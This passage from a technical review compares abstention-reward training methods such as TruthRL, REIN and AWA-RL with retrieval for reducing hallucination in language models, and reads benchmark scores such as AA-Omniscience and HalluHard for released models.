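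*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a check on the reasoning with a reward for abstaining. After reasoning, the model writes a short judgement of whether its draft answer is reliable, and it earns a reward if the judgement is correct. It then answers or abstains, and abstaining earns a reward only if none of 16 attempts found the right answer, much as in KARL.

On a set of difficult maths problems, the share of Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers that the model had judged reliable fell from 45% to 15%. Huang and colleagues use this share to measure hallucination, so a wrong answer that the model doubted doesn't count as a hallucination. After training, the model still answered about 33% of all the problems wrongly and 51% correctly, compared with 36% and 49% for TruthRL.

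## Comparisons between training signals and retrieval

Rewarding abstention can stop a model from inventing a violinist's birth year, but the user still doesn't learn when she was born. Retrieval can supply the year if the search finds a page that gives it. If the search fails, whether the model abstains or invents a year depends on its training. A fair comparison therefore has to test both methods on the same model.

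### TruthRL with and without documents

Wei and colleagues, who developed TruthRL, measured each model with and without retrieved documents, before and after training with a reward that ranks an abstention above a wrong answer. The table gives averages over four question sets. The first three columns are percentages of all questions, and the last is the share of attempted questions that the model got right.

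| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 38 |
| Llama with retrieval | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 41 |
| Llama with TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60 |
| Llama with both | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 27 |
| Qwen with retrieval | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 | 45 |
| Qwen with TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 59 |
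| Qwen with both | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 72 |

Retrieval alone gave Llama 5.6 points more correct answers, but the model also declined fewer questions, and its error rate rose by one point. For Qwen, retrieval alone raised correct answers by 16 points and cut the error rate by 15. The effect of retrieval on hallucination therefore depends a good deal on the model.

The effect of retrieval also depends on the questions. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, retrieval raised Llama's error rate from 64.7% to 73.0% and cut its refusals from 24.8% to 14.5%. On the other three sets, retrieval lowered its error rate by an average of 1.5 points. Perhaps the search often found one of the facts and the model guessed the rest, though the scores alone can't show this.

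Training reduced errors much more than retrieval did, cutting both models' error rates by more than 30 percentage points with or without retrieved documents. For the trained models, retrieval mainly turned refusals into right answers. Llama's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.4% and Qwen's doubled, while Llama's error rate fell and Qwen's rose, each by less than two points.

Combining retrieval with training raised Llama's net score (right answers minus wrong ones) by more than the sum of the separate gains, but Qwen's by less. Llama's score rose by about 5 points with retrieval alone, 31 with training alone and 47 with both, while Qwen's rose by 31, 44 and 62 respectively.

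Some of the extra right answers came from RL in general, not from the reward for abstaining. With retrieved documents, a version of Llama trained with the binary reward, which treats an abstention like a wrong answer, answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% incorrectly. TruthRL's rate of right answers was 7.8 points lower, and its rate of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower. TruthRL is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good.

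Preference training with documents came closer to TruthRL on accuracy than on errors. One round of DPO left Llama with an error rate of 51.1%. After three rounds, each with fresh answer pairs, the model got about as many questions right as TruthRL (44.3%) but still got 31.7% wrong. A fourth round raised the error rate to 42.8%.

A stronger model gains less from the training. On CRAG, the set used for training, TruthRL cut the error rate of Qwen2.5 7B with documents from 38.4% to 17.3%, and that of the 32-billion-parameter version from 27.1% to 18.2%. Their final error rates were similar, but the larger model answered 58% of the questions correctly and the smaller one 50%.

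A model still needs to decline some questions when it has retrieved documents. Wei and colleagues picked out CRAG questions that almost no method could answer even with documents. Llama trained with TruthRL declined 84.5% of these and got the rest wrong. Llama trained with ordinary SFT or with RL using the binary reward gave wrong answers to nearly all of them.

### Fine-tuning or retrieval for new facts

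Abstention training isn't meant to teach a model new facts. Developers who want to add facts can fine-tune the model on text that contains them, or retrieve passages from a searchable collection. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early comparison of the two methods. It tested several small models on questions about established subjects and about events too recent for the models to have learned. Continued training on plain text helped somewhat, but retrieval consistently did better on both kinds of question. The models had trouble learning new facts from the text, but training on many paraphrases of each fact helped.

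Later controlled experiments suggest why. Models learned new facts slowly and lost some old ones. Self-distillation prevented most of that loss in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, so the older verdict against fine-tuning now seems too harsh about models' ability to learn new facts. But those experiments used short facts in a uniform format, and self-distillation doesn't keep facts up to date.

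Fine-tuning on correct answers can also make a model worse at questions outside the training set. In Wei and colleagues' closed-book tests, Llama did worse after ordinary SFT on CRAG. When Llama was given documents, SFT raised accuracy from 37.7% to 41.1% but raised errors from 54.1% to 58.9%, because the model stopped declining to answer. The training and test questions were different, so these results measure the side effects of fine-tuning, not how well the model learned the answers.

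### How retrieval fails

Suppose a user asks when Maren Oldvik, the invented violinist, was born. The search may find nothing about her. It may find a page about another violinist called Oldvik, and the model may use that woman's birth year. Or it may find the right page, which gives 1987, and the model may write 1991 anyway. A better search engine would help with the first two failures but not with the third.

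In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) built a dataset that separates cases where the evidence is missing from cases where the model ignores it. They collected facts from Wikipedia whose references were dated after 23 May 2024, so the Llama and Mistral models they used could not have learned them. For each question, they made one prompt that included the passage with the answer and another that contained only similar passages without the answer. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it included anything the passages did not support.

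Llama 2 7B Chat hallucinated in 71% of its replies when the retrieved text lacked the answer and in 43% when the text contained it, so its hallucination rate would have remained high even with perfect retrieval.

Qwen3 4B, a smaller but much newer model, hallucinated in 2.9% of its replies when the answer was missing and in 8.3% when it was present. It had mostly learned to decline to answer when it lacked evidence, and its remaining errors came more often from going beyond the passage. Some of what it added may have been true, since Qwen3 4B came out well after the cut-off date and could have learned some of these facts.

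These figures measure whether the retrieved documents support the reply, as the document-grounded benchmarks do. If the retrieved page gives the wrong birth year and the model copies it, the reply counts as faithful. Training a model to follow its documents more closely would make this mistake more likely.

### RAGognizer's detection head

Ridder and colleagues then trained models to separate supported from unsupported text internally. They attached a small classifier, the detection head, to a middle layer of the model. At each token of a reply, the head reads the model's activations and estimates the probability $\hat p_t$ that the token is hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Flash had labelled replies from four models token by token, with $y_t = 1$ for a hallucinated token and 0 for any other. The training loss adds the head's errors to the usual loss:

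$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\sum_t \left[y_t \log \hat p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-\hat p_t)\right]$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. If "1991" is labelled unsupported and the head gives that label a probability of 0.2, the second term is 1.6, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. Most earlier detectors were classifiers trained on a model whose weights stayed fixed. Here, training also updates LoRA adapters in the layers below the head, so the model's activations change to make hallucinated tokens easier to recognise.

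All figures in the table are percentages of replies. The refusal columns are calculations from the published scores.

| | Hallucinated, answer present | Hallucinated, answer missing | Declined, answer present | Declined, answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.0 | 70.9 | 10 | 36 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on reference answers | 60.9 | 26.8 | 58 | 75 |
| Llama 2, RAGognizer | 15.5 | 11.1 | 4 | 87 |
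| Qwen3 4B | 8.3 | 2.9 | 3 | 87 |
| Qwen3 4B, RAGognizer | 5.5 | 1.7 | 1 | 92 |

Overall, Llama 2's hallucination rate fell from 57.0% to 13.3%. The trained model declined far more of the questions it should decline and declined fewer of those it should answer. Most of the closed-book methods failed to do both. This task is easier in one respect, because the evidence for deciding whether to answer is in the prompt, whereas a closed-book model has to estimate what its own weights contain.

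Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers made Llama 2 decline to answer more than half of the answerable questions. Some of the 60.9% may therefore be replies wrongly stating that the passages don't contain the answer.

It is less certain that the detection head caused the improvement, because the two models differed in training data as well as loss. The ordinary model trained on reference answers, while the RAGognizer model trained on labelled replies from other models. Training on the same replies with $\lambda$ set to zero would have been a cleaner control. On Qwen3 4B, the hallucination rate fell by only two points, from 5.6% to 3.6%. The untrained Qwen hallucinated less than half as often as the trained Llama 2, so a developer still using Llama 2 would reduce hallucination more by switching to Qwen than by adding this training.

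The head can also warn of hallucinations during generation, since it scores each token as the model writes it and adds only 3.7 million parameters. Ridder and colleagues tested it on questions from PopQA, measuring how often a hallucinated answer got a higher warning score than a supported one. This happened 96% of the time when the document agreed with what the model probably knew, 94% when it contradicted that knowledge, and 69% with no document. Guessing would give 50%. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on how the reply relates to the document, so it can't replace a closed-book confidence estimate.

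Ridder and colleagues did not check whether the training harmed other abilities. Only one person checked the labels, and that person read just 100 replies.

### AWA-RL: when a search agent should give up

A search agent can search again if its first search fails, so it has to decide when to stop searching as well as whether to answer. Standard RL for such agents rewards only right answers, so an agent gains nothing by abstaining when its search fails. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, first tried the obvious correction, a fixed reward for abstaining. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B from scratch with a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining, it declined 99.9% of questions. An untrained agent often fails at multi-step search, while declining is easy and always earns the reward.

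Their method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), sets the reward separately for each question. An earlier version of the agent, trained without any reward for abstaining, attempts every training question, and the share of attempts that succeed gives an estimate $p$ of how likely it is to be right. The base reward for abstaining is:

$$R_{\text{base}} = 1 - \max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma}$$

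Zhang and colleagues use a "courage" factor, $\gamma$, which ranges from 0 to 1, with lower values making abstaining less attractive. For a question that the agent gets right 30% of the time, the base reward for abstaining is 0.70 if $\gamma$ is 1 but only 0.21 if $\gamma$ is 0.2. The average reward for answering is 0.30, so the agent should abstain when $\gamma$ is 1 and answer when it is 0.2. At $\gamma = 0.2$, answering has the higher average reward whenever $p$, the probability of a correct answer, is above roughly 25%.

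A second adjustment guards against collapse. The reward for abstaining moves towards −1 if the agent abstains on more of a batch of attempts than the estimates of $p$ predict, and towards 1 if it abstains on fewer. Suppose the predicted share is 20%. If the agent abstains on 60% of the batch, the reward for abstaining on the question above falls from 0.21 to −0.39, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. If it abstains on only 10%, the reward rises to 0.61.

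In the main experiment, the agent first imitated 5,000 searches by a stronger model and then trained with RL on 5,000 questions, searching Wikipedia. The averages over three sets of questions that each require several facts were:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 22 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 | 30 |
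| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 25 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 1$ | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 | 30 |

With $\gamma$ at 0.2, AWA-RL reduced wrong answers by 15.7 points and right answers by 2.3 points. Its reported accuracy on attempted questions rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. A fixed reward of 0.2 reduced wrong answers by about as much, but reduced right answers by almost three times as much.

Zhang and colleagues prefer $\gamma = 0.2$ because it has the highest score on their metric, RA-F1. They present the metric as new, but it has the same formula as SimpleQA's F-score and can reward guessing in the same way. At their highest score of 58.5, any guess with a better than 29% chance of being right raises the score. $\gamma = 1$ has a better net score than $\gamma = 0.2$, but at that setting AWA-RL is no better than a fixed reward of 0.6.

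The stronger argument for AWA-RL is its stability. When the agent trained from scratch, without first imitating searches, AWA-RL at $\gamma = 0.2$ got 45.9% right and declined 24.6%, while every fixed reward tested above zero produced an agent that answered nothing correctly. Mixing unanswerable questions into the training data also had unpredictable results. When they made up 30% of the questions, the agent trained from scratch declined 52% of the test questions, but the one that had first imitated searches declined only 2%.

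Language models tend to know less about minority cultures and languages with little written text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tying the reward to past success may therefore lead an agent to say more often that it doesn't have enough information when asked about them. That is better than inventing an answer, but it is a reason to improve the search collection as well as the reward.

### HalluHard: real citations, unsupported claims

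Those trials used small models and short answers. The benchmark *HalluHard* (February 2026) tests commercial models on conversations that need long answers with citations. It has 950 opening questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. For the first three subjects, a judge model takes up to five claims from each reply, searches the web for the cited source, opens the full text where it can (including PDFs), and checks that the source exists and supports the claim. For programming, the judge checks each whole reply for invented packages, imports or function calls.

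The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the two models tested both ways, each with its own provider's search tool.

| | Court cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Opus with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
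| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved Opus's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by 29%. GPT-5.2's rate rose by two points on court cases and Opus's by three on programming, but both increases are small enough to be noise. Both models are from late 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the newest models.

The rates without search also count some true claims as hallucinations, such as when a model states a medical guideline correctly but can't recall the right document to cite. Part of the improvement from search must therefore come from finding citations for things the models already knew.

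On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. But even with search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus's lacked support in the source they cited. *HalluHard* attributes this partly to PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. A model that has seen only a paper's title and summary can cite it correctly and still invent its details. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus more often cited encyclopaedic pages, which may explain much of the gap in their rates of unsupported claims.

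Mistakes can also persist through a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in a later one, presumably because the model generates later replies as if its earlier text were correct. Checking only the newly retrieved documents would miss these repeated errors.

*HalluHard* includes a smaller closed-book test that asked models about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models made more things up about the obscure items and more often declined to answer about the invented ones. A faint memory of a real paper may be enough to make a model guess. A system that searches only when the model says it doesn't know would therefore skip the search on many questions that most need it.

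### Cost, delay, updates and private data

Training is paid for once per model, while retrieval adds computation and delay to every question. If a system adds 1,000 words of documents to each prompt, the model has to process them even when it could have answered correctly without them. The user also has to wait for the search, and waits longer if an agent searches several times in a row, whereas training a model to abstain doesn't slow its replies.

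However, training takes more compute than the final run alone. AWA-RL needs a trained agent to attempt every question before the main training begins, and the estimates from those attempts have to be redone for each new base model. Training also depends on a good grader. When Wei and colleagues graded TruthRL's answers with a simple rule instead of a language model, Llama declined to answer 96% of the CRAG questions and got none right.

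Retrieval's clearest advantage is that it makes facts easier to update. If a company changes a price, it can edit one page, and the next answer can use the new figure. Changing a fact in the model's weights takes more training, which risks disturbing other facts. Abstention training doesn't solve this problem, because the old price was correct when the model learned it, and the model may give it just as confidently after the price changes.

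Retrieval also suits private data better than training does. A search system can check which documents each employee may see and stop using a document as soon as someone deletes it. Once a fact is in the weights, anyone who can use the model may be able to extract it, and it is difficult to remove. Retrieval alone doesn't make the data safe, since the documents still go to whichever company runs the model.

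For private, recent or obscure facts, retrieval should come first. Abstention training is worth adding if the model often answers when the search has failed, as Llama 3.1 8B did. Qwen3 4B already declined 87% of the questions whose answers were missing from its passages, so its developers might gain more from making it stick to the passage. Training alone makes sense for a system that works offline or has to reply immediately, if its users can accept many refusals.

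Developers who combine knowledge-aware training with retrieval should give the model the retrieved documents when testing which training questions it can answer. Otherwise, they may label a violinist's birth year as unknown because the base model never produces it on its own, and train the model to say "I don't know" even when a retrieved page contains the answer.

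## Evidence from released models

Most of the trials used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are far larger, and outsiders can usually study only the finished model. AA-Omniscience is useful for this because readers can work out from its scores how often a model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or did neither.

### Two leaders in December 2026

Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on version 1.1 of the benchmark, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest Omniscience hallucination rates, at 4% each.

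The net score is accuracy minus the error rate, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right (57%, or anywhere from 51% to 63% given rounding in the published scores).

Carbon's accuracy is harder to determine. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes that rate as the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, Carbon was wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of the remaining 55%). Carbon isn't among the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. At a 4.2% hallucination rate, a net score of 64 corresponds to an accuracy of about 65%, so Carbon's accuracy is at most that.

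| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 45 to 65 |
| Wrong | 12 | About 2 |
| Declined or partly right | 9 | 33 to 53 |
| Share right, of right and wrong answers | 87% | 95% to 98% |

Which model is more reliable therefore depends on the measure. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly overall, but Carbon is right on a larger share of the questions it answers. Carbon is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 to 3.5 times the benefit of a right one, depending on where Carbon's accuracy falls within its range.

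News reports don't always make the distinction. A headline by Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls Carbon the frontier model "least likely to hallucinate", which fits its hallucination rate but omits how often it declines to answer. Voss treats 4.2% as the share of factual questions on which Carbon hallucinates, but that is at least about twice the true share. The same mistake would inflate Fable 5.2's error rate from 12% to 57%.

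A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. Artificial Analysis at one point listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate on the earlier version, at 1%. A model of that size can't know most of the answers, so it must have declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer.

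The questions behind these figures are hard by design, and the models answer them without search, so the figures are not error rates for everyday use. Long answers with citations are a different problem, one that the best late-2025 models had not solved: on HalluHard, they hallucinated often even with web search.

### A year of changing scores

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook both, with a net score of 13 and an accuracy of 53%, and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*.

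Those results come from version 1, so they are not directly comparable with the current ones. The table includes both versions, and some of its figures are calculated from published scores. The columns for right, wrong, and declined or partly right answers give percentages of all questions.

| | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Omniscience hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
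| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro improved mainly by declining more questions. Its hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Combined with its net score of 33, that implies an accuracy of about 55%. Out of every 100 questions, it gave about 19 fewer wrong answers than its predecessor but only about two more right ones. Abstention training had a similar effect in the trials with small models. Google's rates then fell much further, to 4% for Carbon and Argon, a drop so large that a new set of questions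 is very unlikely to explain it.

For a while, Anthropic's models instead became more likely to guess when they didn't know the answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also attempted more of the questions it couldn't answer. Per 100 questions, it gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score didn't change. Users would prefer Fable 5.1 if they care more about getting right answers than avoiding wrong ones, and Fable 5 otherwise.

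A model can have a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor and still get a better net score. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose by 14 points from Opus 4.8's, to 50%, while its net score rose by 7. Opus 5 must therefore have gained more right answers than wrong ones.

Fable 5.2's improvement seems to come from greater knowledge. Per 100 questions, it gave about 12 more right answers and 12 fewer wrong ones than Fable 5.1, while the share of questions it declined or answered partly right stayed at about 9%. The change in benchmark version makes the exact gain uncertain, but most models scored slightly lower on version 1.1, so the new questions probably don't explain a 24-point rise.

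### What the laboratories report

OpenAI has used a test called PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people. Its system card for o3 and o4-mini, from April 2025, gave these results:

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 but also gave more correct answers. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that finding the cause would take more research. If the hallucination and accuracy rates are both shares of all questions, o1 gave no definite answer to about 37% of them and o3 to 8%. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result to its size, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

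All three are reasoning models trained with RL. Shi and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers in RL can stop a model from abstaining. This could explain the change from o1 to o3, but that is a guess because OpenAI hasn't published the rewards it used.

Four months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 listed reducing factual hallucinations as a training aim. OpenAI said it had trained the models to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when relying on their own knowledge. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, the share of factual claims with errors was 65% lower for the reasoning version of GPT-5 than for o3. The models could browse the web in that test, so better searching may account for part of the gain.

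A closed-book comparison is more informative. In September 2025, when OpenAI presented the paper by Kalai and colleagues, it published SimpleQA results for o4-mini and its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors as o4-mini, almost entirely because it declined to answer more questions. It also gave slightly fewer correct answers, so it would rank below o4-mini on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

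Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3 Pro emphasised knowledge, citing a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified as progress in factual accuracy. The same model had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience. The two results are compatible because a model that knows many facts and guesses the rest can do well on SimpleQA Verified.

### Why these scores can't credit a training signal

A new commercial model may differ from the last one in size, training data, fine-tuning and RL at once, whereas a controlled trial changes one thing at a time.

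Size mostly affects accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that accuracy is strongly related to size among models with published weights, and attributes Fable 5's lead in June 2026 mainly to higher accuracy. The hallucination rate doesn't follow size in the same way. At launch, Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. The later stages of training are therefore a plausible cause when the rate falls but accuracy barely changes, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

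That still leaves many possible causes. Google could have changed the SFT answers, the preference pairs or the RL reward, any of which can make a model decline more often. It could also have added a safeguard outside the model's weights, such as the one Kalai and colleagues tested on GPT-5, which abstains when two answers disagree. Outsiders who see only the final replies can't easily tell such a safeguard from a better-trained model.

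Newer training data can also help, because it is more likely to include a given fact. Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, while Gemini 3 Pro's ends in January 2025. More recent data may also include the benchmark's published questions, though version 1.1 leaves out those released with version 1.

The amount of reasoning also changes the result. At its three highest reasoning settings, from the highest down, Fable 5.2 has net scores of 67, 65 and 64 and accuracies of 79%, 78% and 77%. Its error rate is therefore about 12% or 13% at all three, and the extra reasoning mostly adds right answers. These differences are small, but as large as some of the gains trials attribute to a training method. Reports don't always give the setting. *Gemini Takes the Lead* notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has three reasoning levels but doesn't specify which one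 produced its benchmark results. For Opus 5 at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis's scores imply a hallucination rate of about 62%, not the 50% that The Decoder reported, perhaps because the two figures come from different settings.

Some scores include answers from more than one model. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request, its system passes the request to another Claude model, and Artificial Analysis counts the reply as Fable's. With Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. With Fable 5.1, other models wrote about 4% of the output. Fable 5's published net score also rose from 40 in June to 43 later in the year, so differences of two or three points between models deserve little weight.

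Developers may also be responding to the benchmark. The best net score rose steeply in about a year, during which Artificial Analysis made both accuracy and the hallucination rate part of its main ranking. Kalai and colleagues would expect this rise if developers train for whatever the leading tests reward. But the models also learned many more facts in that time, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the rise came from the new incentive.

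Abstention training can raise a model's net score by at most the number of points the model now loses to wrong answers. If Fable 5.2 declined every question it now gets wrong and kept all its right answers, its net score would rise by 12 points, from 67 to 79. The same change would have added about 41 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score. For Qwen2.5 7B, one of the small models in the TruthRL trial, it would have added 61 points on that trial's closed-book questions. A method that greatly improves a small model may therefore do much less for a leading one, which has fewer wrong answers to remove.
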